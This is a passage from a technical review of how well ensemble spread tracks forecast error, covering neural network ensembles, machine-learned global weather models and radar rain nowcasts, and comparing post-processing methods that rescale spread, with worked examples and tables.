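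*Verification of the Forecast Errors Based on Ensemble Spread* (2014) objects that this approach still treats the spread as a forecast of the error itself. Grimit and Mass make the same objection to the correlation.

A more serious weakness of the error-spread score is that it is proper but not strictly proper. It gives the same score to both ensembles in the cold front example, because they have the same mean and variance and neither is skewed. It can even score a forecast with the wrong mean as well as the correct forecast. For the exponential rainfall, the correct forecast has $\mu=5$, $\sigma^2=25$ and $\gamma=250$, which makes the expression in the brackets $-y^2+20y-50$. A normal distribution with a mean of 10 mm, twice the correct value, and a variance of 50 gives the same expression. The two forecasts therefore get the same error-spread score whatever happens, whereas the CRPS would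 favour the correct one.

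## Does spread track error in ensembles of neural networks?

The spread of an ensemble of neural networks can track its error on data that resemble the training data, provided that the spread includes the noise in the outcomes. If each network gives only one best guess, the spread leaves out this noise and is usually too small. Networks that predict whole distributions include it and usually come much closer to the diagonal. On unfamiliar inputs, however, the error of either kind can grow much faster than the spread.

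### What disagreement between networks measures

Networks trained separately to give a single best guess of the same temperature share part of their error, and the rest differs with their random starting weights.

Write $n$ for the variance of the noise in the outcomes, $c$ for the mean square of the common error and $d$ for the variance of the individual errors. If the three are unrelated, an ensemble of $M$ networks has

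$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=d,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right]=n+c+\frac{d}{M}$$

The spread includes only the individual errors. In a reliable ensemble the squared error is $(M+1)/M$ times the variance, or $d+d/M$, so these networks pass the test only if $n+c=d$, and nothing in their training promotes that equality.

If the noise has a variance of 1 and the networks' disagreement has a variance of 0.2, the spread is 0.45 degrees. If there are many networks and their shared error adds 0.2 to the mean squared error, the total is 1.2 and the RMSE is 1.10 degrees, more than twice the spread.

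The obvious repair is to add the variance of the noise to the variance of the predictions. That gives 1.2, or a spread of 1.10 degrees, which matches the error. But the match depends on the size of the common error:

| Mean square of the common error | RMSE | Spread from disagreement alone | Spread with the noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.45 | 1.10 |

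Disagreement among the networks is a proxy for their error, which cannot be measured from the ensemble alone. The proxy works as long as the two rise and fall together, which they often do, because a shortage of training examples tends to increase both.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, show how training on more examples affects disagreement. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each to predict El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs at irregular intervals, in simulations from a climate model. The first ensemble was trained on the simulated years up to 1949, the second on the years up to 2024 and the third on the years up to 2098. When they tested all three on other simulations of 1850 to 1949, the networks in the first ensemble disagreed most and those in the third disagreed least. The benefit of adding networks levelled off after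 10 to 20, as we would expect if only the networks' individual errors average out.

### Adding the noise

To add the noise, developers usually train each network to output a variance as well as a mean. An ensemble of such networks is often called a deep ensemble. The training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the network's two outputs. The second term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the first penalises a large variance everywhere. If the squared errors of similar training cases average 4, the sum is smallest when the variance is also 4. The network therefore learns the size of its errors on the training data. If it has fitted those data too closely, the variance will be too small for new cases.

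Yang and Yee combine the networks' outputs with the law of total variance, which adds the average variance within the networks to the variance between their means:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\mu_i-\hat{\mu}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of the networks' means. If their predicted noise variances average 1 and their means have a variance of 0.2, the total variance is 1.2, as in the table.

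A mean and a variance are not always enough to describe the noise. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, trained a network to output 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. For the 90th percentile, their training penalises an outcome above the predicted value nine times as heavily as one equally far below it. The total penalty is therefore smallest when about a tenth of outcomes lie above the prediction. They found that a normal distribution described daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations fairly well. For satellite measurements of rainfall, the percentile network did much better than one that predicted a normal distribution. These were single networks, so their spread did not include disagreement between networks.

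The sum in the law of total variance can also be too large. It is correct if each network predicts only the noise variance, but a well-calibrated network predicts a variance that matches all of its own errors. If the noise variance is 1 and the common and individual errors each add 0.2, each network should predict a variance of 1.4. Adding the disagreement of 0.2 gives 1.6, but the squared error of the ensemble mean is only 1.2 because averaging removes the individual errors. The sum counts those errors twice, which makes the ensemble's spread 15 percent too large.

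McAfee and Barnes describe the same problem in their El Niño ensembles, which forecast the probabilities of four categories, from La Niña to El Niño. Each ensemble picked the right category more often than its best single network did. But for forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensemble's probabilities scored worse than that network's. McAfee and Barnes attribute this partly to training each network on all lead times at once, and partly to averaging, which improves accuracy without narrowing the predicted distributions.

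The double counting should grow with the number of networks. In the example, the spread would be 7 percent too large with two networks and 14 percent too large with sixteen. That may explain the clear trend that Yang and Yee report as networks are added, in ensembles of 2 to 16 networks for the forces on a missile. They describe the trend inconsistently. Their abstract says that the ensembles increasingly underestimate uncertainty, while their introduction says that they become underconfident, which means they overestimate it. Double counting makes the spread too large, which fits the introduction. Their data came from a simulation without random noise, so a network could learn variance only from its own errors, and the double counting should have been especially strong.

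### Results on familiar data

A 2023 comparison by Haynes and colleagues shows how much the missing noise can matter. Its first task used synthetic data with one input and one outcome, whose scatter varied with the input and was sometimes skewed. In the second, networks estimated dewpoint, a measure of humidity, at 256 heights over the central United States from satellite data and weather-model profiles. Weather balloons supplied the true values. In both tasks, three networks learned to predict a distribution, while a fourth used Monte Carlo dropout and learned only to minimise squared error.

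| Method | Synthetic data: ratio | Synthetic data: SSREL | Dewpoint: ratio | Dewpoint: SSREL (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Flexible distribution | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Several outputs | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 4.09 |

The four mean predictions were about equally accurate in each test, so the differences come almost entirely from the spread. The square of the ratio is roughly the share of the squared error that the spread accounts for. For dropout, that share is 13 percent on the synthetic data and 3 percent for dewpoint. Haynes and colleagues also tried dropout rates from 1 to 50 percent for dewpoint, but the rate made little difference.

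They did not test an ensemble of separately trained networks, so their warning that such ensembles often perform poorly is based on the argument about missing noise and on other people's work.

Their third test, on thunderstorms over Taiwan, is harder to interpret. They trained 125 dropout networks with different settings, all of which were overconfident, and 90 networks to predict percentiles of the storm probability, all of which were underconfident. The best percentile network had an SSREL of 0.027, compared with 0.037 for the best dropout network, and the difference was significant in a bootstrap test. But dropout did better on the CRPS, at 0.020 compared with 0.034. They give no spread-skill ratios for this task.

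As explained earlier, a network can forecast the probability of a yes-or-no event perfectly and still lie above the diagonal, so the overconfidence of the dropout networks may not be a fault. Points below the diagonal are more informative. When the average probability is correct, the spread can at most equal the RMSE, apart from a small correction for ensemble size, so a larger spread means that either the average probabilities or the spread was wrong. Either could be wrong here. Haynes and colleagues trained the percentile networks with a penalty that favored correct storm forecasts over correct forecasts of no storm, which tends to push probabilities up. They also estimated the spread from the percentiles with a formula for normal distributions, which works poorly for probabilities of rare events.

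Dropout did much better in Sun and colleagues' study of gravity waves, where it had the best spread-skill ratios of the three methods. This is probably because their networks imitate formulas in a climate model, which always give the same drag for the same inputs. The spread therefore leaves out almost no noise, and the networks' disagreement only has to match the error they share. Dropout's good result on such a task is no reason to expect a good result on weather observations.

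Chemists use the same plot, which they call error-based calibration, for predicted properties of molecules. The stated uncertainties for the molecular energies that Pernot re-examined were close to the right size after accounting for sampling noise, but they could still be far too small for a new class of molecules.

### One network in place of twenty

Training many networks is expensive, so some developers use an evidential network, which estimates both kinds of uncertainty by itself. It outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances. Three of them, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine the uncertainty:

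$$\text{noise}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{model uncertainty}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The variance attributed to the model equals the variance attributed to the noise divided by $\nu$, so it is twice as large when the network outputs $\nu=0.5$.

Schreck, Gagne and colleagues, in *Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), compared evidential networks with ensembles of 20 networks that each predicted a normal distribution. For the main ensemble, they trained each network on a different part of the data. All the networks used data from a measuring tower at Cabauw in the Netherlands to estimate friction velocity, which measures the drag between wind and ground, and the flows of heat and moisture from the ground into the air.

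In Schreck and colleagues' plots of error against total spread, the two matched more closely for the evidential networks than for the ensemble. The evidential networks' spread matched their error for all three quantities in more than half of the test cases, those where both were small. At larger spreads, the error levelled off for heat and moisture while the spread kept growing, so the networks became underconfident. Schreck and colleagues judge that the ensemble's total spread was well calibrated only for heat. They don't report SSREL or spread-skill ratios, so the size of the evidential networks' advantage is unclear.

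The comparison was also uneven. Evidential training penalizes confident mistakes, and Schreck and colleagues tuned the weight of this penalty separately for each quantity to make the predicted distributions as well calibrated as possible. The ensembles had no such weight to tune. Even after tuning, the evidential networks occasionally gave unrealistic uncertainties, and networks with similar overall calibration gave different uncertainties for extreme cases.

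The two methods also divided the uncertainty differently. Most of it was model uncertainty in the evidential networks' estimates, but noise in the ensembles' estimates. At least one of these divisions must be wrong, because the noise for given inputs is a property of the data, and both methods used the same data. A spread-skill diagram of total spread can't show which is wrong, because its points are the same however the total is divided between noise and model uncertainty.

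### Why familiar data say little about unfamiliar inputs

This matters most when a network is given inputs unlike its training data. Noise often dominates the error on familiar data, so an ensemble can do well there even if its estimate of model uncertainty is useless. In the example with a noise variance of 1 and a squared error of 1.2, a single network that reported only the noise would have a spread of 1.00 and an RMSE of about 1.10 if averaging removed its individual error. Its ratio would be 0.91, which looks good even though the spread includes no model uncertainty. The dewpoint network that predicted a normal distribution also had a ratio of 0.91, and by design it could not represent model uncertainty.

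Unfamiliar inputs mainly increase the errors that the networks share, which are small on familiar test data. If every network learned from thermometers that read a degree too low in extreme heat, every network will predict a degree too low in a heatwave. If the networks all have the same structure, they may also extend a trend beyond the training data in the same way. Changing the random starting weights doesn't reveal either mistake. In the last row of the first table, the shared error has grown but the disagreement has not, and the ratio falls to 0.63 even with the noise included.

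Even a large test set will rarely reveal this if it is drawn at random from the same records as the training set. Schreck and colleagues warn that evidential networks may become underdispersed if, for example, developers train them on analyses of past weather and then apply them to forecasts, but they did not test this. Redrawing the diagram with data from the new conditions would test it directly.

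### Redrawing the diagram for a warmer climate

Sun and colleagues did this for the gravity-wave networks, which they had trained on a simulation of the preindustrial climate. They applied the networks to a simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 degrees warmer. For each vertical profile of the atmosphere, they plotted the error against the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the predictions. For a normal distribution, this range is 1.35 times the standard deviation, so the points for a reliable ensemble would no longer fall on the diagonal. The plot can still show whether the same spread goes with the same error in both climates.

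For waves from weather fronts, the relationship between spread and error largely held in the warmer climate. For waves from storms, the Bayesian and dropout networks made much larger errors there at the same spread, so someone who had used the original plot to decide which predictions to trust would have accepted many bad ones. The variational autoencoder's error at a given spread rose less, and its spread grew considerably, which could have served as a warning.

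On ordinary test data, the autoencoder had looked like the worst of the three methods for storms, with the highest SSREL and the lowest ratio. That ranking therefore did not predict which method's spread would best track its errors in the new climate. Sun and colleagues caution that this is a single test case and that different settings might have reduced the differences between the methods.

The contrast between storms and fronts probably comes from the inputs. The formulas that the networks imitate were the same in both climates, but storms released much more heat in the warmer one. Among the most extreme values of this heating, the average distance from the training data was 3.6 times as large in the warmer climate. For the corresponding input for fronts, it was only 1.1 times as large. The R-squared of a network without uncertainty estimates also fell more for storms, from 0.93 to 0.79,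 than for fronts, from 0.97 to 0.95.

Retraining one layer of that network on a single month from the warmer simulation raised the R-squared for storms to 0.91. This restored much of the lost accuracy, but R-squared does not measure spread, so an ensemble retrained this way would need a new spread-skill diagram.

### Disagreement as an alarm

McAfee and Barnes also tested their El Niño ensembles on a simulated warmer future. The networks' predictions began to get worse in the first half of this century, and from about 2040 the networks also disagreed more. Both changes were larger in the two ensembles whose training data ended in 1949 or 2024 than in the one trained on the whole period. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, however, the networks' average estimate of the noise fell slightly, so a user who relied on that estimate alone would have become a little more confident while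 the predictions got worse.

In this study, disagreement was therefore a useful warning that errors had grown, but a poor measure of how large they had become. Predictions that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated most, although disagreement rose by about the same amount from every starting state. Disagreement rose most for forecasts a few months ahead, whereas the networks' scores worsened proportionally more for forecasts five to ten months ahead.

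The reason is that McAfee and Barnes measure disagreement as the variance of the networks' probabilities, with $M$ in the denominator. By the identity used earlier to show why spread should equal error, this variance equals the average of the networks' squared errors minus the ensemble's squared error, whether or not El Niño occurs. Suppose two networks give El Niño a 60 and an 80 percent chance, so their average is 70 percent. If El Niño occurs, the networks' squared errors average 0.10 and the ensemble's is 0.09. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.50 and 0.49. The disagreement is 0.01 in both cases, although the ensemble's squared error is more than five times as large in the second.

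More disagreement thus guarantees a larger benefit from averaging, but it doesn't guarantee that the average has a larger error, which has to be checked against outcomes. McAfee and Barnes found that error and disagreement both rose after the climate shift. A spread-skill diagram for the later period would show whether the individual forecasts with the most disagreement were also the least accurate.

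Developers who have no simulation of the future can run a similar test by leaving the hottest years, or an entire region, out of the training data and drawing the spread-skill diagram for those cases alone. The result applies only to the kind of change they chose. An ensemble's spread may track its error in unusually hot years but fail to do so after a new satellite starts supplying its inputs.

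## Does spread track error in machine-learned weather forecasts?

In recent machine-learned global weather forecasts, average spread roughly matches average error after the first few days. There is much less evidence that spread is larger where and when errors are larger. In the most direct test, Xaurora was overconfident where its spread was low. At least one model that forecasts rain from radar images has less than half the spread needed to match its error, even on average.

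### How the models produce spread

A network trained only on squared error gives one prediction for each input, and its best prediction is the average outcome. In the earlier cold-front example, the temperature will be either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal probability. If the network predicts 15, its squared error is always 25. If it predicts 10 or 20 at random, it is right half the time and wrong by 10 degrees the other half, so its squared error averages 50. Training on squared error therefore discourages spread even if the network has a source of randomness.

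GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained this way, produces blurry weather maps that resemble the average of an ensemble. It also forecasts winds that are too weak at long lead times, because an east wind and a west wind cancel when averaged. Price and colleagues made a GraphCast ensemble by altering the model's starting states. The alterations they used for their own model, GenCast, did not give GraphCast enough spread, so they added further random disturbances. The ensemble was still underdispersed for almost every variable and lead time.

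One solution is to give the network random numbers as an extra input and train it on the CRPS. For two members, this score is their average distance from the outcome minus half the distance between them. If the outcome is either 10 or 20 degrees, two members that both forecast 15 are 5 degrees from the outcome and 0 degrees apart, so they score 5. Two members drawn independently at random from 10 and 20 are also 5 degrees from the outcome on average, but they average 5 degrees apart, so their expected score is 2.5. Because lower scores are better, training encourages the network to turn its random input into different forecasts.

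NeuralGCM works this way, using random fields whose smoothness in space and time is learned during training. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) describe a global model from NVIDIA that uses random fields of several sizes and durations. They warn that when training uses only two members and one is exactly right, the fair version of the CRPS is zero wherever the other lies, so the other can drift far away. They therefore began with 16 members and the ordinary CRPS, and switched to the fair version later.

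GenCast is a diffusion model. Price and colleagues trained it by adding random noise to the true 12-hour change in the weather and having the network recover the clean version. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, calling the network 39 times for each 12-hour step. A new draw of noise gives a different forecast. The network still minimises squared error, but only in removing noise. At first, its estimate is close to the average of all possible outcomes. As the noise falls, the partly formed forecast makes some outcomes more likely than others, and the estimates become more specific.

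If the model jumped straight from pure noise to the network's first guess, every member would be close to that average, with almost no spread. Using fewer steps to save computing time therefore risks losing spread. *Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows for Few-Step Precipitation Ensembles* (2026) measures this loss in a related kind of model for rainfall. With 16 steps, the spread was between 82 and 91 percent of what was needed to match the errors, depending on the size of the rainfall pattern. With four steps, it was between 26 and 38 percent for patterns with wavelengths of 2 km or more, and between 41 and 77 percent for finer detail.

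Xaurora combines the two approaches. It starts from the current weather instead of pure noise and reaches the weather six hours later in ten small steps, adding fresh noise at each. Walt and colleagues trained it on the CRPS, using pairs of members. They also trained a version on absolute error instead. In five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, that version's ensemble-mean error was not significantly different, but its CRPS was 25 percent worse. A sampler that adds noise can therefore still produce a poor ensemble if it is trained only for accuracy.

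The models also differ in how they represent uncertainty about the current weather. GenCast starts its members from slightly different states, and NeuralGCM learns to perturb the starting state. Xaurora and FourCastNet 3 start every member from the same state, so all their spread comes from noise added during the forecast.

### What the spread-skill ratios show

All four teams trained their models on ERA5 and also compared their forecasts with it. In these tests, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 each had 50 ensemble members, and Xaurora had 10.

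| Model | Test year | Correction for ensemble size | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2019 | multiplies the ratio | above 1 at first, usually close to 1 from day 2 or 3 |
| NeuralGCM | 2020 | reduces the squared error | about 1 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2020 | multiplies the ratio | slightly above 1 for up to 24 hours, then below 1, then gradually back towards 1 |
| Xaurora | 2022 | reduces the squared error | generally below 1, especially at first, and about 1 by day 15 |

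The ratio also depends on the variable. In Price and colleagues' comparison, the ratio for ECMWF's conventional ensemble was mostly close to 1, but the ensemble had too little spread for temperature near the ground and at 300 hPa, and for humidity at 700 hPa.

GenCast's high ratio in the first days is partly an artefact of comparing forecasts with a single analysis. Price and colleagues tested this by starting every member from the same analysis. This generally improved the ratio for the first step or two but worsened it from about day 2 or 3 onwards. The CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed.

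That explanation doesn't work for FourCastNet 3, whose members all start from the same state but also have too much spread on the first day. A small part of the excess may arise because Bonev and colleagues give the members noise in pairs with opposite signs, so some of it cancels in the ensemble mean. If the cancellation were perfect, a reliable 50-member ensemble would have a ratio of 1.02 after the usual correction. Any larger excess would mean that the model responds too strongly to the noise at first.

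Small differences between published ratios mean little. Walt and colleagues recalculated the scores of ECMWF's ensemble using 10 members and 56 starting dates, and most of their results matched the official scores for the same year within the margin of error. But for the height of the 500 hPa surface about five days ahead, their ratio was 2.8 percent lower, mainly because of the choice of dates. The ratio also depends on the reference data. Walt and colleagues note that operational models have larger errors against ERA5 than against ECMWF's operational analysis, especially in the first days, so their ratios would be lower against ERA5. None of the ratios in the table was calculated against weather station measurements, so they do not show whether the spread is right for temperatures measured at a station.

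An ensemble can have a better spread-skill ratio than another and still forecast worse. Walt and colleagues trained a second version of Xaurora, with the same starting model and training score, that makes a single pass through the network with a random input instead of taking ten small steps. For temperature near the ground, the single-pass version had the better ratio until about day 6, but its CRPS and the error of its ensemble mean were substantially worse throughout the forecast.

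Bonev and colleagues say spread-skill ratios near 1 indicate that observations and ensemble members are interchangeable. This claim is too strong, because an ensemble whose faults offset each other can pass both this test and the rank histograms they offer as confirmation. Kochkov and colleagues more cautiously call a ratio of about 1 a necessary condition for calibrated forecasts.

The ratios indicate that these models had roughly the right amount of spread on average, over one year and relative to ERA5, but a model with the same spread every day could achieve that too. The CRPS gives some further evidence, since GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. But GenCast's ensemble mean was also at least as accurate on 96 percent of them, so its better CRPS could come largely from the accuracy of the mean.

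Maps of the spread-skill ratio can reveal regional problems that a global figure hides. Kochkov and colleagues mapped the ratio for ten-day forecasts. ECMWF's ensemble had a global ratio of about 1 but was consistently underdispersed in the tropics, whereas NeuralGCM was not. Each point on these maps averages over a whole year, so they cannot show whether the spread is larger on the more uncertain days.

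### Xaurora's errors at different levels of spread

Walt and colleagues point out that a global ratio of 1 does not guarantee that spread follows error locally. They therefore also sorted the points of each map into bins by relative spread, as described earlier, and compared spread with error in each bin for forecasts two and five days ahead.

Xaurora was overconfident where its spread was low, and it remained so after Walt and colleagues widened the ensemble until its overall ratio was close to 1. The good overall ratio therefore did not reveal the mismatch at low spread. Someone who relied on Xaurora most where its members agreed would see larger errors than the spread suggested.

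One possible cause is that Xaurora does not account for uncertainty in the starting state. If the missing variance is about the same everywhere, the shortfall would be most noticeable where the spread is small, as with the thermometer noise earlier. Walt and colleagues suggest that including this uncertainty could improve the spread at short lead times, but they have not tested whether it would correct the low-spread bins.

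Another possible cause is the sampling noise of a ten-member ensemble, which puts some places in the low-spread bins by chance. For example, the true uncertainty might vary across the map so that about two thirds of places are within a factor of 1.65 of the median. Even if a ten-member ensemble were perfectly reliable, its error would then be about 1.45 times its spread in places where the spread is a quarter of the map's root-mean-square value. With 50 members, the error there would be only 1.07 times the spread. Correcting the error for ensemble size does not move the misplaced cases to the right bins.

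So some of Xaurora's apparent overconfidence may be sampling noise. The benchmark described earlier, which treats one member as the truth, would help measure how much.

It is also unclear whether Xaurora is worse than other models in this respect, because the binned plot compares the original Xaurora only with its widened version. The plot leaves out ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast, although both appear in the plots of overall ratios. Walt and colleagues already had ten-member forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble for the same 56 dates, so they could have drawn its curve under nearly identical conditions.

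The test could also be too easy. A fixed map of spread could bring the curve onto the diagonal, as in the earlier example of the two islands, although Walt and colleagues say that only spread that changes with the weather can do so. Real regions also differ in how hard they are to forecast, and the storm tracks are usually harder than the tropics. Dividing each place's spread by its own usual value, and its error by its usual error, would test more strictly whether spread follows error from day to day.

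Finally, the 56 forecasts supply some 58 million pairs of spread and error at each lead time, about a million per forecast map. The effective sample is smaller because neighbouring points share the same weather and all the forecasts come from a single year.

### Other tests of whether spread follows error

As early as 2020, Scher and Messori examined overall averages and also correlated the spread and error of individual forecasts. Unlike the overall ratio, that correlation can show when spread is unrelated to error.

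*Tyche* (2026), which introduces a global model that generates a forecast in one step, instead compares maps. They show the spread and the absolute error of the ensemble mean side by side, for temperature, air pressure and wind near the ground five days ahead. The paper reports a "precise spatial correlation" between the two, judged by eye, and concludes that training on the CRPS has made the spread reliable.

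Visual similarity between maps of spread and error is weak evidence that spread tracks error. In a single forecast, even a perfect ensemble's spread map should not closely match the error map, because the case-by-case correlation between spread and error has a ceiling. Averaging many forecasts would make the maps more alike, but they could then agree just because regions such as the Southern Ocean are always stormy. Visual similarity also can't show whether the spread is the right size, since the maps would look equally alike if every spread were halved and the colour scale adjusted.

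*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* does use a binned diagram, though not for real weather. It sorts the cases by spread into bins of 100 and draws a separate curve for each of three lead times, which avoids the pooling problem described earlier. With only 100 cases per bin, however, the RMSE would typically vary by about 7 percent by chance, even if the cases were independent.

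*Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) draws binned diagrams for real forecasts of the probability that a new thunderstorm will form 10 to 60 minutes ahead. They plot the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, against the variance of the ensemble. Two ensembles of neural networks trained from different starting weights, one of which also used dropout, had much lower Brier scores at low variance than an ensemble of Bayesian networks. At high variance, the scores of all three were about the same.

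The study also discarded the cases with the highest uncertainty and found that the error of the rest usually fell. It treats this as a sign that the uncertainty is well calibrated, but the test only shows that cases with higher uncertainty tend to have larger errors. For rare events, even that pattern can arise just because spread and error both rise with the predicted probability. If a network correctly gives a storm a 1 percent chance, the expected squared error is about 0.01, whereas for a 30 percent chance it is 0.21. Networks also tend to disagree less about very small probabilities. To find out whether the spread adds information beyond the predicted probability, the analyst would have to compare cases with similar probabilities but different spreads.

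### Rain from radar

A generative model's rain forecasts can be far from reliable. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) tests a 16-member ensemble against radar measurements of the water in storm clouds. Both spread and error grow as the forecast extends further ahead, but their ratio stays at about 0.43, so the spread accounts for only about 18 percent of the squared error. Errors in the radar measurements could explain such a low ratio only if they made up most of the squared error.

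The paper describes the low spread as common in this kind of forecasting, where developers accept it in exchange for sharper images. It suggests that adjusting the spread or using a larger ensemble might help, but even with unlimited members the ratio would still be about 0.43. To raise it, the model would have to produce members that differ more from one another.

*Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows for Few-Step Precipitation Ensembles* adds that an overall balance between spread and error would not be enough for rainfall either, because too much spread in light rain can hide too little in heavy rain. Binning by spread would reveal this if heavy rain also has the larger spread. Otherwise, analysts can group cases by forecast rainfall. The heavy-rain bins matter most for flood warnings but usually contain the fewest cases.

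## What happens when spread is adjusted to pass the test?

Developers can make almost any ensemble pass the test by adjusting its spread after making the forecast. The radar-based rain ensemble with a spread-skill ratio of 0.43 would have a ratio of 1 if every member lay 2.3 times as far from the ensemble mean. Whether the forecasts would improve depends on why the spread was wrong.

### One multiplier

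The simplest adjustment moves every member away from the ensemble mean, or towards it, by the same factor $k$:

$$x'_{ij}=\bar{x}_i+k\,(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)$$

Setting $k$ to 1 divided by the spread-skill ratio makes the new ratio 1. The ensemble mean, its errors and the ranking of cases by spread stay the same. The adjustment fully corrects the spread of the earlier ensemble with spreads of 0.50 degrees on calm days and 1.50 on stormy ones. It doesn't change the ensemble with spreads of 2.00 and 2.45, because that ratio is already 1.

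A multiplier that increases spread also enlarges the differences in spread between cases, even if those differences are only noise. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* calls this the "spread-inflation problem". If the variation in spread were pure noise, the best adjustment would give every case the average spread, but a multiplier can only remove the variation by setting every spread to zero.

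Suppose a large ensemble has made 2,000 temperature forecasts, which we sort by spread into four equal groups. The variances in the groups are 1, 2, 3 and 6 square degrees, and the mean squared errors are 4.1, 4.3, 5.1 and 6.5. The variance averages 3 and the squared error averages 5, so the ratio of spread to RMSE is 0.77 and the multiplier $k$ is 1.29. In the last group, the spread of 2.45 degrees was already close to the RMSE of 2.55, but the multiplier raises it to 3.16.

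### A line from variance to squared error

A line has two adjustable numbers, one for the average level of the uncertainty and one for how much it varies. It predicts the squared error as $a+b\,s^2$. In the example, the four variances differ from their average by −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the squared errors differ from theirs by −0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and 1.5. Multiplying these pairs and adding the products gives 7, and the squares of the first set add up to 14. The slope and intercept are therefore

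$$b=\frac{7}{14}=0.5,\qquad a=5-0.5\times 3=3.5$$

If tomorrow's forecast has a spread of 2 degrees, its variance is 4, and the line gives an expected squared error of 3.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. The adjusted spread is the square root, 2.35 degrees. A forecast with a spread of only 0.5 degrees would be adjusted to 1.90 degrees. The multiplier would have given 2.58 and 0.65 degrees, and the second of these is far too small.

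Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression applies this idea to a complete forecast. It predicts a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on the ensemble:

$$y_i\sim N\!\left(\alpha+\beta\,\bar{x}_i,\;\;a+b\,s_i^2\right)$$

"Nonhomogeneous" means that the variance changes from case to case. The method builds on *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts* by Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003), who used a line for the standard deviation instead of the variance and chose the four numbers that gave the past observations the highest probability. *COBASE* (2025), which describes a method for restoring the relationships between places after such an adjustment, uses the variance version and chooses the numbers that minimise the CRPS on past cases.

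*COBASE* does not allow $a$ or $b$ to be negative, so that the predicted variance cannot be negative. If an ensemble's spread is larger when its errors are smaller, the best permitted $b$ is zero, and the method then ignores the spread. But the restriction also rules out a useful correction for the ensemble with spreads of 2.00 and 2.45 degrees. Its variances are 4 and 6 and its squared errors are 1 and 9, so it needs a slope of 4 and an intercept of −15.

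### Pulling the variance towards its average

Rupp and colleagues propose a "corrected variance" that changes only how much the variance varies. With $\overline{s^2}$ for the usual variance at a place and SRS for the slope of the diagram there, it is

$$s^2_{\text{corrected}}=\overline{s^2}+\mathrm{SRS}\,\left(s^2-\overline{s^2}\right)$$

They print the formula with the inverse of the slope, but they cannot have intended that. In the example, dividing by 0.5 would turn the smallest variance, 1, into −1. Multiplying by the slope pulls an unreliable variance towards its average, which is the effect they describe.

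At their Swedish point, where the slope was 0.62, a forecast with a variance 30 percent below average would be adjusted to 19 percent below. In eastern Canada, where the slope was close to zero, nearly every forecast would get the average variance. Rupp and colleagues note that the method assumes a straight-line relationship that does not change over time.

Here are the three adjustments applied to the four groups:

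| | RMSE | Original spread | Multiplier | Corrected variance | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.02 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Group 2 | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.58 | 2.12 |
| Group 3 | 2.26 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Group 4 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 3.16 | 2.12 | 2.55 |
| Spread-skill ratio | | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Slope (SRS) | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variation in spread | | 32% | 32% | 15% | 9% |

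The multiplier fixes the ratio but makes the slope worse. The corrected variance fixes the slope but leaves every point above the diagonal, so it is enough only where the average variance is already right. The line fixes both the ratio and the slope, and its points lie almost on the diagonal.

### Less variation for the user

After the line adjustment, the spread varies by only 9 percent, so a user sees nearly the same uncertainty every day. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* reports that postprocessing had a similar effect on forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the Brahmaputra's flow. It made the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but removed the information the varying spread might have carried.

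In an earlier conference abstract, *Verifying and Postprocesing the Ensemble Spread-Error Relationship*, Hopson, Knievel and colleagues (2013) describe the two systems, a temperature ensemble with 30 members and a river ensemble with 51. Both systems used quantile regression, which uses a few selected predictors to predict each percentile of the outcome separately. The abstract is more optimistic, saying that the calibrated forecasts had an informative relationship between spread and error.

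The four groups show how reliability can improve while variation shrinks. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between variance and squared error in single cases is 0.13. It stays at 0.13 after the adjustment because, as Jewson points out, a linear adjustment to either quantity doesn't change their correlation. But the ceiling for a perfect ensemble falls from 0.35 to 0.13, because the adjusted variance varies less. The normalised correlation therefore rises from 0.37 to 1.00, although the ensemble ranks the cases as before.

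In this example the user loses no useful information, because anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can recover the original spread, and the errors did not follow the variation that disappears. Quantile regression is more flexible and could also discard useful information. The abstracts do not distinguish between losing useful information and losing variation that the errors did not follow.

### How much does varying spread add?

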